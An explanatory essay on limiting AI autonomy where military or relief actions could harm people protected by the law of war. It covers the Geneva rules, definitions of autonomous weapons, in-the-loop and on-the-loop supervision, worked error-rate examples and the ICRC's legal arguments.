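# Limiting AI systems to human supervision when they act on civilians and other protected persons in war and relief work

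## Who is protected, and what a cap on autonomy would limit

A cap on autonomy sets the highest level of independence an AI system may have for a given kind of action. In war and the relief work around it, the cap discussed here would require that a human approve, or be able to stop, any action by an AI system that could kill, injure, detain or deprive someone whom the law of war protects. Armed forces have for decades used machines that pick out and shoot down missiles without a human choosing each one, and they are now starting to use AI to help find other targets. States have been arguing for more than ten years about what limits to set.

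Suppose a surveillance drone films a village near a front line, and image-recognition software marks one man as a probable fighter because he is carrying something long on his shoulder. An armed drone may then attack him, a patrol may arrest him at the next checkpoint, or the authority that hands out food may remove him from its list. He could be a fighter with a rocket launcher, a farmer with a pipe or a medic with a folded stretcher, and the law treats those three men very differently.

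### Two meanings of "protected person"

The proposed cap uses "protected persons" in the broad sense, meaning everyone whom the law of war (also called international humanitarian law, or IHL) forbids attacking or singles out for special care. Most of them are civilians. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protected Persons* also lists wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces, the medical and religious staff attached to them, and prisoners of war. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), a treaty usually called Additional Protocol I, protects civil defence workers such as rescue crews and firefighters in Article 62, and has separate articles on relief staff and journalists.

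Enemy soldiers can be protected too. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which means anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Civilians lose theirs only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* points out. This is a 2025 position paper, updated in 2026, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote this body of law. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires treating him as one.

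A cap has to apply whenever the action *could* affect a protected person. A rule that took effect only once somebody had established that the man with the pipe was protected would come too late, because the software may have got his status wrong.

Article 4 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on civilians in wartime, uses "protected persons" for a much smaller group: those who, in a conflict or occupation, are in the hands of a party or occupying power of which they are not nationals. It excludes nationals of a state that the Convention does not bind. It also excludes neutral nationals on a belligerent's territory, and nationals of an allied state, as long as their own state has normal diplomatic relations with the power that holds them. The Lieber Institute's *Who Is Protected by the Fourth Geneva Convention?* explains that combatants are excluded too, because the first three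 Conventions cover them when they are wounded, shipwrecked or captured.

Article 4 does not cover the man in the village if his own government strikes him off the food list, because he is that government's national. When an enemy sees him only on a screen, he is arguably not yet in that enemy's hands, so Article 4 may not cover him then either. The broad sense covers him in both situations, provided he is a civilian. A cap that accidentally used the Article 4 definition would miss much of what its supporters want it to cover.

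### The three rules on attack

Three rules in Additional Protocol I govern whether anyone may lawfully attack him.

- *Distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52): the parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- *Proportionality* (Article 51(5)(b)): nobody may launch an attack if the civilian death, injury and damage to expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
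- *Precautions* (Article 57): those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

Proportionality allows an attacker to kill civilians incidentally, within limits, when the target itself is lawful. So a cap that covered only the people a system targets would leave out many of the people it can kill.

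Some military powers have not joined the treaty. According to the *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, while the United States had signed but not ratified it, and Israel and India had not signed. The ICRC also counts all three rules as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty.

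The rules also cover only attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Other provisions govern the arrest and the food list. Under Article 45, if there is doubt whether a captured person who took part in hostilities is a prisoner of war, that person is protected as one until a competent tribunal decides. Article 54 prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. Both articles are relevant to decisions that software can now prepare, though neither mentions software.

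### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In March 2026 the US Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The expert talks in Geneva have since arrived at wording for that lethal class, but most definitions had long used the same two verbs, select and engage. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match the target profile, a generalised set of features that represents the intended kind of target. The user knows what kind of object the weapon is meant to hit, but not which one it will hit, or exactly when and where.

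The word "select" can mislead, because humans do part of the selecting. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) describes how an operator chooses a category, such as vehicles that fit certain parameters, and the machine searches for members of it. One of his examples is Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that detects, tracks and fires at incoming threats without operator input during the engagement. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted it.

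Phalanx is decades older than today's machine learning, and the definition does not require AI. A simple landmine meets it. The sensor is a plate, the profile is anything heavy enough to press it down, and whoever laid the mine does not choose who steps on it. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. A cap written for "AI systems" would therefore leave out some of the least discriminating autonomous weapons, although a separate 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that joined it. It would also give a developer a reason to argue that a product runs on fixed rules and is not AI.

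Autonomous navigation alone does not make an autonomous weapon. If a human chose the target, the ICRC would not count a drone as an autonomous weapon, even if it flies itself around hills and through jamming or locks on to the chosen vehicle.

A decision-support system also falls outside the definition, because it recommends targets or other decisions to a human, who formally decides. Sari distinguishes such software, which informs a decision to use violence, from an autonomous weapon, which applies the force itself and is therefore subject to the law on weapons. That law includes the duty under Article 36 of the Protocol to review a new weapon's legality before adopting it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes this distinction. It argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets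 and determines when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever drone or missile delivers the force.

The outcome of that argument makes little difference to the man in the village. The same mark on the same image can go to an officer or straight to an armed drone. A cap that named a type of device would cover one route and miss the other, which is a good reason to define the cap by actions.

The breadth of the definition also matters. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the definition served that declaration. But they find the common definition too broad, since it covers landmines, missile interceptors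 and perhaps even a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. The chatbot is a weak example, at least against the ICRC's definition, in which "engage" means to apply force. Their complaint about breadth is still fair, because a rule that suits a ship's air-defence gun will not suit a machine that hunts people.

### In, on and out of the loop

A system is *in the loop* when it proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it before acting. It is *on the loop* when it acts by itself unless a supervising human stops it in time, and *out of the loop* when no human can approve or stop its individual actions after activation. Supervised operation means that a system is either in the loop or on the loop.

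The three levels of human control differ in what an armed drone does if its operator leaves her desk. With a human in the loop, the drone keeps circling and does not attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks, though she could have prevented this by staying. With a human out of the loop, it attacks whether or not she is there.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls an on-the-loop weapon "operator-supervised" and expressly counts it as autonomous. A cap that requires supervision would therefore still permit many autonomous weapons. The directive's "semi-autonomous" category is close to in-the-loop but looser, because the operator may select either individual targets or "specific target groups", so one approval can cover several people. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*,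 a 2026 commentary, says that people routinely confuse these classes. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, described by CSIS, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

Lawyers disagree about what the precautions rule requires if a weapon can choose when to strike. The ICRC holds that before commanders activate the weapon, they must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike across the whole area and period in which it will be active. Sari replies that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon is about to hit, so nobody can fully meet it at activation. If he is right, some verification has to happen after activation, and only the machine can do it if no human is supervising.

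### The four settings of a cap

"Keep a human in control" is not yet a rule that anyone could apply. Lundgren and Wood propose defining autonomous weapons with a template whose blanks include the level of autonomy, the functions in which the system has it, and whether the targets are people or objects. A cap needs much the same blanks, plus one for exceptions. It has to state which actions it covers, which people those actions may affect, what level of supervision it requires, and when a lower level will do. Filled in, a cap might read:

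> An AI system may not carry out or trigger an action until a human has approved that particular action (*level*), if the system's users can foresee the action killing, injuring or detaining a person, or cutting a person off from food, water, shelter or medical care (*action*). This rule covers anyone whom the law of war protects or may protect, whether that person is the target or a bystander (*people*). A system that intercepts incoming missiles, shells or uncrewed aircraft may fire without approval if a human watches in real time and can stop it, and if its users do everything feasible to keep civilians out of the danger area (*exceptions*).

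Under this rule, the drone may keep filming the man and the software may keep marking him, since neither is a listed action. The attack, the arrest and the removal from the food list would each need a human's approval. If the first setting had covered only "attacks", the arrest and the removal would not have needed approval.

The second setting also covers bystanders, because of the proportionality rule, and people of doubtful status, as Article 50 does. An army could still let a weapon pick out tanks by itself in empty desert, where its users foresee no protected person, though even that would be in question if a crew climbed out to surrender.

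The sample is strict on the third setting, because it requires human approval and allows mere supervision only as an exception. A looser cap would accept either in every case. For strikes on people, the strict version is close to the treaty ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target humans, since a weapon that waits for a human to approve each target is not autonomous. For objects, the ICRC would go further than the sample and confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships and radars. It would also allow these weapons only in situations without civilians, and limit how long, how widely and how often they may strike. The sample also applies to software, arrests and aid, which the ICRC's paper does not cover.

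The exception follows existing practice fairly closely. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians, and almost always with a human who can intervene in real time. But an interceptor that never aims at a person can still kill one if, as Lundgren and Wood mention, debris from the destroyed target falls on an inhabited area. The sample attaches conditions to the exception because of this risk.

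## How approving each action differs from being able to stop it

The sample cap requires an operator to approve a drone's attack on a person but only to supervise a missile interceptor. How much either arrangement protects the man in the village depends on what the weapon does if the operator does nothing, and on how much time she has.

### One attack in six steps

An attack by a partly autonomous machine runs through about six steps. Sensors detect something, software classifies it, the system proposes a strike, a human or the software decides, the weapon strikes, and someone or something assesses the result. For the man with the pipe on his shoulder, the steps might go like this:

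| Step | In the loop | On the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | The drone's camera picks up a man on a path | The same |
| Classify | Software matches the pipe to a rocket launcher and marks him as a probable fighter | The same |
| Propose | A request appears on the operator's screen, and the drone keeps circling | A notice appears on her screen, with the time left before the drone attacks |
| Decide | She studies the images, then approves or refuses | The software's match settles it, unless she stops the attack in time |
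| Strike | Only after she approves | When the time runs out |
| Assess | She looks at the result, and another strike needs another approval | The software may judge the result and strike again unless she stops it |

Under both forms of supervision, the operator starts with a man the software has already marked as a probable fighter. Real on-the-loop systems need not display a countdown. The operator can step in from when the target appears on her screen until a stop order would come too late.

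Both arrangements were common before the current wave of AI. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counted 154 military systems with some autonomous targeting ability. In 50 of them, the software advised and a human decided whether to attack. Another 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases and vehicles from incoming projectiles. The institute could not tell which arrangement applied to 31 more, and nearly all the rest were unarmed.

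### If the operator does nothing

An operator at her desk may still do nothing, because she is busy with another drone or cannot decide whether she is looking at a pipe or a rocket launcher. In that case, just as if she had left, an in-the-loop system holds its fire while an on-the-loop system attacks.

An operator's indecision matters for protected persons because the rule is that anyone of doubtful status counts as a civilian. An in-the-loop operator who cannot decide complies with that rule by waiting. An on-the-loop operator with the same doubt has to press the stop button, and if she hesitates too long, the drone kills a man who might be a farmer.

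Holding fire is the more dangerous default when a missile is incoming. If a ship's gun needs approval to fire and the operator is distracted, the missile gets through, and there may be wounded sailors and medical staff on board. This is the main reason navies accept a gun that fires unless somebody stops it.

Many air-defence systems can work either way. SIPRI describes one mode in which the operator must approve every launch, and another in which the system fires by itself within set limits while the operator can abort. On American warships with the Aegis combat system, crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences, the choice of mode depends on the threat and how close it is. "In the loop" and "on the loop" therefore often describe a setting that a commander can change during a battle, and a cap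 would have to apply to the setting in use. Similarly, the Department of Defense's directive puts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes through the same senior approval review as other autonomous weapons. Exceptions include supervised defence against attacks on bases, ships and vehicles.

The default may soon change for other kinds of targeting too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that humans now initiate actions, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's new chapter is about the future,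 but under the change it describes, humans would go from approving actions to being able to stop them.

### How long the operator has

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A stop button does not meet that definition if nobody can press it in time, and real designs differ greatly in how much time they give operators.

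In its automatic mode, the Phalanx naval gun carries out all six steps of an engagement. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a US government fact sheet, lists them from search and threat evaluation through firing to kill assessment and cease-fire. According to SIPRI, the computer evaluates a threat by calculating whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving, and the gun engages only objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the operator fires.

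According to the naval blog Naval Gazing, a ship's close-in guns typically detect a missile at around 6,000 yards and open fire at around 2,000. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 4,000 yards between in about twelve seconds, and one flying twice as fast takes six. Kunstmann (2025) writes in the US Navy's account, *Close-in Weapons Systems*, that such guns exist to respond faster than humans can. In twelve seconds an operator can stop the gun if she already knows that the radar track is a friendly helicopter coming home, but she can hardly begin to investigate.

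So most of the useful supervision happens earlier. Someone decides when to switch the system on and how wide to set the speed limits. SIPRI reports that crews of air-defence systems also generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during operations, to create zones where it is safe to fire. An attentive operator with a stop button adds to those precautions but cannot make up for their absence.

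Active protection systems leave even less time. They are mounted on tanks and other armoured vehicles, where they detect an incoming rocket or missile and usually fire a small rocket or a blast of shot at it. According to figures SIPRI cites, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. To stop one launched from ten metres away, it would have to react in about half a millisecond. SIPRI concludes that this is far too short for a human to authorise or supervise the engagement, although the crew inside the vehicle can override the system or shut it down.

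The ICRC nevertheless lists active protection among the human-supervised defences that let a user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. The crew can turn the system off when its own infantry or villagers are standing next to the tank. But if "on the loop" means that a human can stop the individual shot, active protection is out of the loop, even with an attentive crew. Read strictly, the sample cap's exception for interceptors would not cover it. Anyone who wanted to keep these systems legal would have to write a separate exception, probably with conditions on when a crew may switch them on. Bystanders would need those conditions because many of the systems use explosive rounds. SIPRI cites a report that Israel's Trophy system caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but adds that combat use had been too limited to say much about the danger to civilians.

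Loitering munitions, at the other end of the range, are drones with a warhead that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. Their endurance gives an operator time that a ship's gunner does not have. Watts and Bode (2023) documented a global sample of 24 in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. With some, the operator watches video and chooses the target. Others can find targets by themselves, and Sari places two Israeli models, Harpy and Harop, in the same group of systems as Phalanx. If the target is a fixed radar, a four-minute check may make no difference to the attacker, but a mobile launcher may drive away in that time.

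The operator of a drone with terminal guidance must choose and mark the right vehicle or person before the drone locks on and steers itself through the last stretch of the flight. The Department of Defense classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous, along with "fire and forget" munitions, including those that lock on only after launch. For these it relies on tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. If an ambulance has driven into the seeker's field of view by then, the weapon may hit it even though the operator approved only a strike on a tank.

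Terminal guidance also shows that a weapon can require approval and still be impossible to stop. Suppose the operator correctly identifies a fighter and approves the strike, but the fighter drops his launcher and raises his hands while the drone is in flight. Once the attackers see this, they must call off the strike, but they cannot if the drone no longer takes orders. An on-the-loop drone that still accepted a stop order could have spared him. A cap meant to protect him in both situations would have to require approval beforehand and, wherever the design allows, a way to abort afterwards.

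### When the data link fails

Until recently, losing contact with the weapon was a smaller problem. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a paper from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, notes that older sensor-triggered weapons were mostly defensive and often fixed in place, with their operator on site. A ship's gun is operated from on board, but a drone's operator may be many kilometres away, relying on a radio link that terrain or an enemy jammer can cut.

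If the link fails before the operator approves an attack, an in-the-loop drone does not attack. It can circle, fly home or land, depending on its design. If the link fails after approval, a drone with terminal guidance normally continues to the target the operator chose.

An on-the-loop drone attacks unless its operator stops it. It may receive no stop order because the operator agrees with the attack, because she has fallen asleep or because the link is dead, and a drone programmed only to check for a stop order attacks in all three cases. While the link is down, no one can stop the drone, so it is effectively out of the loop. Designers can avoid this by making the drone act only while it receives a regular signal from the operator's station, so that it holds its attack if the link fails. The drone would still attack if the operator were asleep, because her station would keep sending the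 signal.

Some designs already shut down if they lose contact with the remote operator. According to SIPRI, published details suggest that Trophy does this when it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle then has no protection against rockets, a risk an army may accept more readily for a machine than for a crew. The shutdown also gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, which opponents of a cap emphasize.

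The 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications were degraded or lost, the weapon could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition, which replaced it, does not contain that rule. It requires more generally that a weapon complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon that loses its link but stays within those limits could arguably continue its attack.

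Users may be able to move the same drone from one level of supervision to another by changing its software. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that soldiers normally control the Kargu, a small drone with an explosive charge, remotely. But it cites a UN report that says the Kargus in Libya had programming that let them attack without any contact with a soldier. The programming alone does not show that any of them attacked a person in this way.

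### One operator and many machines

SIPRI reports that in a 2016 US Navy exercise, one operator supervised thirteen robotic boats as they worked together to identify, surround and harass an "enemy" vessel. If she had divided her attention equally, each boat would have received less than five minutes an hour.

If those boats had been armed and she had been in the loop, approving each attack, they would often have had to wait for her. Requests would have piled up, some targets would have got away, and her commander would have had a reason to press her to approve faster. If she had been on the loop, able only to stop attacks, the boats would not have had to wait, and each could have attacked during the fifty-five minutes when she was looking at another one. A supervisor can't stop an attack if she isn't watching it, so adding machines can push an on-the-loop system out of the loop without any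 change to its design. The same problem arises when one weapon handles many targets. The Russian S-400 air-defence system can reportedly engage more than 36 at once.

Swarms, in which many cheap drones act as one unit, make it harder to say what the operator is approving. A central controller directing all the drones could forward each proposed strike to a human, but this takes a lot of bandwidth and fails if an enemy disrupts communications. The drones can instead coordinate among themselves with little or no communication, and SIPRI found that military planners seemed to prefer this. A human can then approve the swarm's task without seeing the individual strikes.

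The Department of Defense's directive lets one approval cover a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. An officer who sends drones against a tank column on the north road is using semi-autonomous weapons, while one who sends them against any tank of that model in the valley is using autonomous ones. The distinction is sensible because somebody has at least looked at the column, but one decision still covers every crew in it.

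### A worked example

A made-up example shows how checking time and the default interact. Suppose a system makes 60 proposals an hour, and 5% of them, or three an hour, wrongly target a protected person. A proper check catches 80% of these errors but takes four minutes, so one operator can check 15 proposals an hour.

An operator in the loop who checks properly reviews 15 proposals an hour, of which 0.75 are wrong on average. She catches 80% of those, so 0.15 wrong strikes an hour get through. The 45 proposals she never reaches lapse.

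When she is on the loop and does proper checks, she again covers 15 proposals and stops 0.6 wrong strikes. The other 45 go ahead unchecked, so 2.4 of the three wrong strikes get through.

*In the loop, with hurried checks.* Her commander wants her to deal with all 60 proposals, so she spends one minute on each and catches only 20% of the errors. She again stops 0.6 wrong strikes on average, and 2.4 get through.

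If she never refuses a correct proposal, the results per hour are:

| Arrangement | Proposals checked | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop, four-minute checks | 15 | 14.25 | 0.15 |
| On the loop, four-minute checks | 15 | 57 | 2.4 |
| In the loop, one-minute checks | 60 | 57 | 2.4 |

With hurried checks, a system whose every strike has a human's approval does exactly as much harm as one that strikes unless somebody objects.

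The gap between 0.15 and 2.4 also has a simple explanation. If the system makes *N* proposals an hour, the operator checks *k* of them, a share *e* is wrong and she catches a share *c* of the errors, then the wrong strikes per hour are

- in the loop: *k* × *e* × (1 − *c*)
- on the loop: *N* × *e* − *k* × *e* × *c*

The difference is the number of errors among the proposals that nobody checked, (*N* − *k*) × *e*, which here is 45 × 5%, or 2.25 an hour. If four operators shared the work, they could check all 60 proposals properly, and 0.6 wrong strikes an hour would get through under either form of supervision. What happens when an operator does nothing matters only when there are more proposals than people can check, which is also when an army is most tempted to take humans out of the decision.

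Approval with proper checks reduces wrong strikes sixteenfold, partly through better judgement and partly because fewer strikes are carried out. About 1% of the strikes carried out are wrong with proper checks in the loop, compared with about 4% on the loop, which accounts for a fourfold reduction. The rest comes from carrying out about a quarter as many strikes. A commander would point out that this also means nearly 43 fewer correct strikes an hour.

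The example favors on-the-loop supervision by assuming that the operator finishes each check before the weapon fires. If the system fired 30 seconds after each proposal, a four-minute check would never finish in time. But the example also assumes that she picks her 15 proposals at random. She would catch more errors if the software flagged its least certain matches and she checked those.

### What the label leaves open

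The term "in the loop" doesn't specify how long the operator has to decide or what she can see. In the example, time alone changed the result by a factor of sixteen. But if her screen shows only the word "fighter" and a confidence score of 91%, four minutes are no better than one, because she has nothing to check the label against. With the raw video, the man's movements over the past hour and a list of nearby clinics, she might notice that he has been carrying pipes from a truck to a well.

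She also needs to be free to refuse. Suppose she still spots 80% of the errors but lets half of those through, because her superiors question every refusal and nobody questions an approval. She then stops only 40% of the errors, and wrong strikes in the loop rise from 0.15 to 0.45 an hour, even though the software, the screen and the time are unchanged.

A cap could address some of these problems directly by limiting how many proposals one operator may receive in an hour, listing the information that must accompany each proposal, and letting her refuse without giving a reason. The Department of Defense's directive partly addresses the need for information. It requires clear feedback on what the system is doing and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator.

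## The case for supervised operation as a minimum

The best-known supporters of a binding rule are the ICRC and three campaigning organisations: Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. They all want a new treaty, and they want it to do more than put a stop button in front of a human. As SIPRI (2023) reports, nobody disputes that armed forces must obey the law of war when they use autonomous weapons, but states disagree about how some of its rules apply. The ICRC's case begins with those existing rules and runs in four steps:

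1. The duties of the law of war fall on human beings, who cannot hand them to a machine.
2. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know whom or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.
3. So that person must judge, before activating it, that every strike it could make would be lawful.
4. Nobody can make that judgement without strict limits on the weapon's targets, its area, its running time and its number of strikes.

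The ICRC concludes that a treaty should spell out these limits. It also wants supervision, so that the user can call off a strike when circumstances have changed and the original judgement no longer holds.

### Whose judgement the law requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes this to mean people, because states and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through what human beings decide and do. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a human must determine whether an object is a military objective and judge whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

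States discuss autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2019 the group agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. SIPRI (2021), a study of the legal arguments, points out that this settles who answers for an attack but not how much of the judging a machine may do. Some states and experts hold that the rules on attack require value judgements that only humans can make, however good the technology becomes. Others see the problem as technical and argue that a weapon needs no supervision after activation if the user can predict that it will classify people accurately where it will operate. A middle group reserves the legal decisions for humans but thinks that humans may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when that is likely to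 spare more civilians.

Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical tasks from the legal ones, because a weapon that matches sensor readings against a profile to a set level of confidence already does part of the verification that Article 57 requires. This is a good objection to the first step as the ICRC words it, but a weaker first step is enough for the rest of the argument. SIPRI notes that both main camps expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects. A commander who lets software do the matching must still decide beforehand whether it matches well enough for the place and time of the attack.

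### How much the user knows

The second step is true by definition of a weapon that picks its own targets, but armed forces also use autonomy in other ways. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguish three uses. Autonomous functions can help carry out an operator's intention to strike a particular target, inform the operator's choice of target, or select and engage targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. The ICRC's concern about what the user does not know applies only to the third use.

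Even then, users differ in how much they know about the target. Sari compares two Israeli weapons, relying largely on their manufacturers' descriptions. The Harpy circles over an assigned area and searches for radar signals, comparing each with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives at a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. Its user knows that the target will be emitting a signal that matches a hostile radar's, but not which radar it will be.

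The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and a deep-learning model. Operators normally assign a target to each bomb. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, rank the objects it finds and divide its attack among them. The user would then depend on how well the visual features the model has learned match what the law allows armies to attack.

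The ICRC makes a similar contrast. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one, but a weapon that targets a kind of utility truck enemy soldiers have borrowed may well hit a truck of that kind carrying a fleeing family.

### Whether an attack begins at activation or at the strike

Most of the rules that protect civilians from weapons apply only to attacks, and Article 49 does not specify when an attack begins. This hardly matters for a rifle, but an autonomous weapon may search for hours after someone switches it on before it strikes.

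The ICRC argues that each time the weapon selects and engages a target counts as an attack, and that every one of these attacks begins at activation. First, humans must make the legal assessments, and they must do so before activation because by definition nobody intervenes afterwards. Second, under the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, several of the rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays a mine, even if nobody has stepped on it yet.

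The first reason will persuade only people who already accept that humans must make the assessments. The comparison with mines does not have that weakness, and SIPRI agrees that activating a weapon is probably the closest equivalent to laying a mine. It notes a possible exception for a weapon that is activated far away and starts searching only when it arrives. SIPRI also describes another test, based on when a person comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon starts comparing everyone in the area with its target profile, when it identifies the man with the pipe as a possible target, or when it selects him.

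*Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a United States paper for the GGE, suggests that an attack may start later than the weapon's activation: "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all" (quoted by SIPRI).

Suppose the drone over the village searches for two hours. If the attack began at activation, the commander owed a full legal assessment at that point, and the duty to call off an attack on a protected target lasts for the whole two hours. A unit that can neither watch the drone nor reach it cannot carry out that duty, so treating activation as the start of the attack gives supervision a basis in existing law. If the attack begins only when the drone selects the man, the commander can argue that there was nothing to assess at activation, and no human is involved when the drone makes its selection.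 This can leave nobody obliged to assess the attack at any point.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and some states and experts infer from this that someone must supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Others reply that the article requires only precautions that are practicable at the time. They think a force can comply by foreseeing the weapon's likely effects and choosing a different weapon or tactic if that would reduce the harm. SIPRI observes that this second group has not said whether "at the time" means when the user activates the weapon or when it reaches its target.

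### Sari's dilemma for the ICRC

Sari argues that the late start places greater demands on the attacker. In his view, users cannot verify the target at activation, so they cannot fully judge proportionality then either. To weigh civilian harm against military advantage, they would need to know what the target is and what is next to it. Some of the assessment must therefore happen after activation, so if machines may never make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari concludes that the ICRC should drop its claim that only humans may make such assessments.

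This is a serious problem for the third step, and the ICRC's limits only partly solve it. If a commander has good grounds to believe that everything fitting the profile in an area of open sea is an enemy warship, it matters little which one the weapon finds. On a road through a village, it matters a great deal which truck the weapon finds, and an assessment made two hours earlier cannot account for the particular truck.

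Supervision is still useful despite Sari's criticism. He sees three ways to meet the duties that arise after activation. The weapon can send its sensor data to a human who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. Software can make the assessment, although he reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot judge proportionality. Or the weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would severely limit its military value. Until software can judge proportionality, an army has to choose between human assessment and a weapon that breaks off whenever it detects such a risk.

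The ICRC also argues that an attacker who neglects a precaution cannot excuse himself by saying that his weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If he could have used a slower weapon that would have let a human prevent civilian harm, the law may have required him to use it. This requirement is the closest the existing rules come to a duty of supervision, but it is narrower than a cap because it applies only when a safer alternative was feasible in that attack.

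### What the limits do

Some invented figures show why the ICRC wants to restrict area, time and targets together. Suppose that *r* civilian trucks an hour pass through each square kilometre, that the weapon searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, and that it mistakes a share *p* of the trucks for military vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches is

*r* × *A* × *T* × *p*

With one truck an hour per square kilometre and an error rate of 2%, a weapon that searches one square kilometre for half an hour makes an average of 0.01 wrong matches. With the same software, it makes an average of three if it searches 25 square kilometres for six hours. That is 300 times as many mistakes, because the area is 25 times as large and the search is 12 times as long.

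Each of the ICRC's limits affects a different part of this sum. Limits on area and duration reduce *A* and *T*. Keeping the weapon away from civilians brings *r* towards zero, and restricting it to military objectives by nature lowers *p*, since a tank looks less like a civilian truck than an army truck does. A maximum number of strikes limits the harm if the other estimates are wrong. They could easily be wrong, because the commander has to guess *r* in advance and a road closure nearby may divert all that road's traffic through the search area. A supervisor watching the video could see that traffic arrive.

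The ICRC says that users must "ensure" that any and all possible strikes are lawful, but even the small search leaves some risk. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out almost any weapon. Sari recounts that the diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I rejected a duty to "ensure" correct identification as unrealistic, and required attackers to do everything feasible instead. Elsewhere, the ICRC asks users to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes and to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty. On that milder reading, the fourth step holds up well, because a commander can make a reasonable forecast for half an hour over one square kilometre, but hardly for six hours over twenty-five.

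### Weapons that go on learning

Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that in normal use nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC puts autonomous weapons in this class if their users cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapons do, and says that using one would be "tantamount to blind firing".

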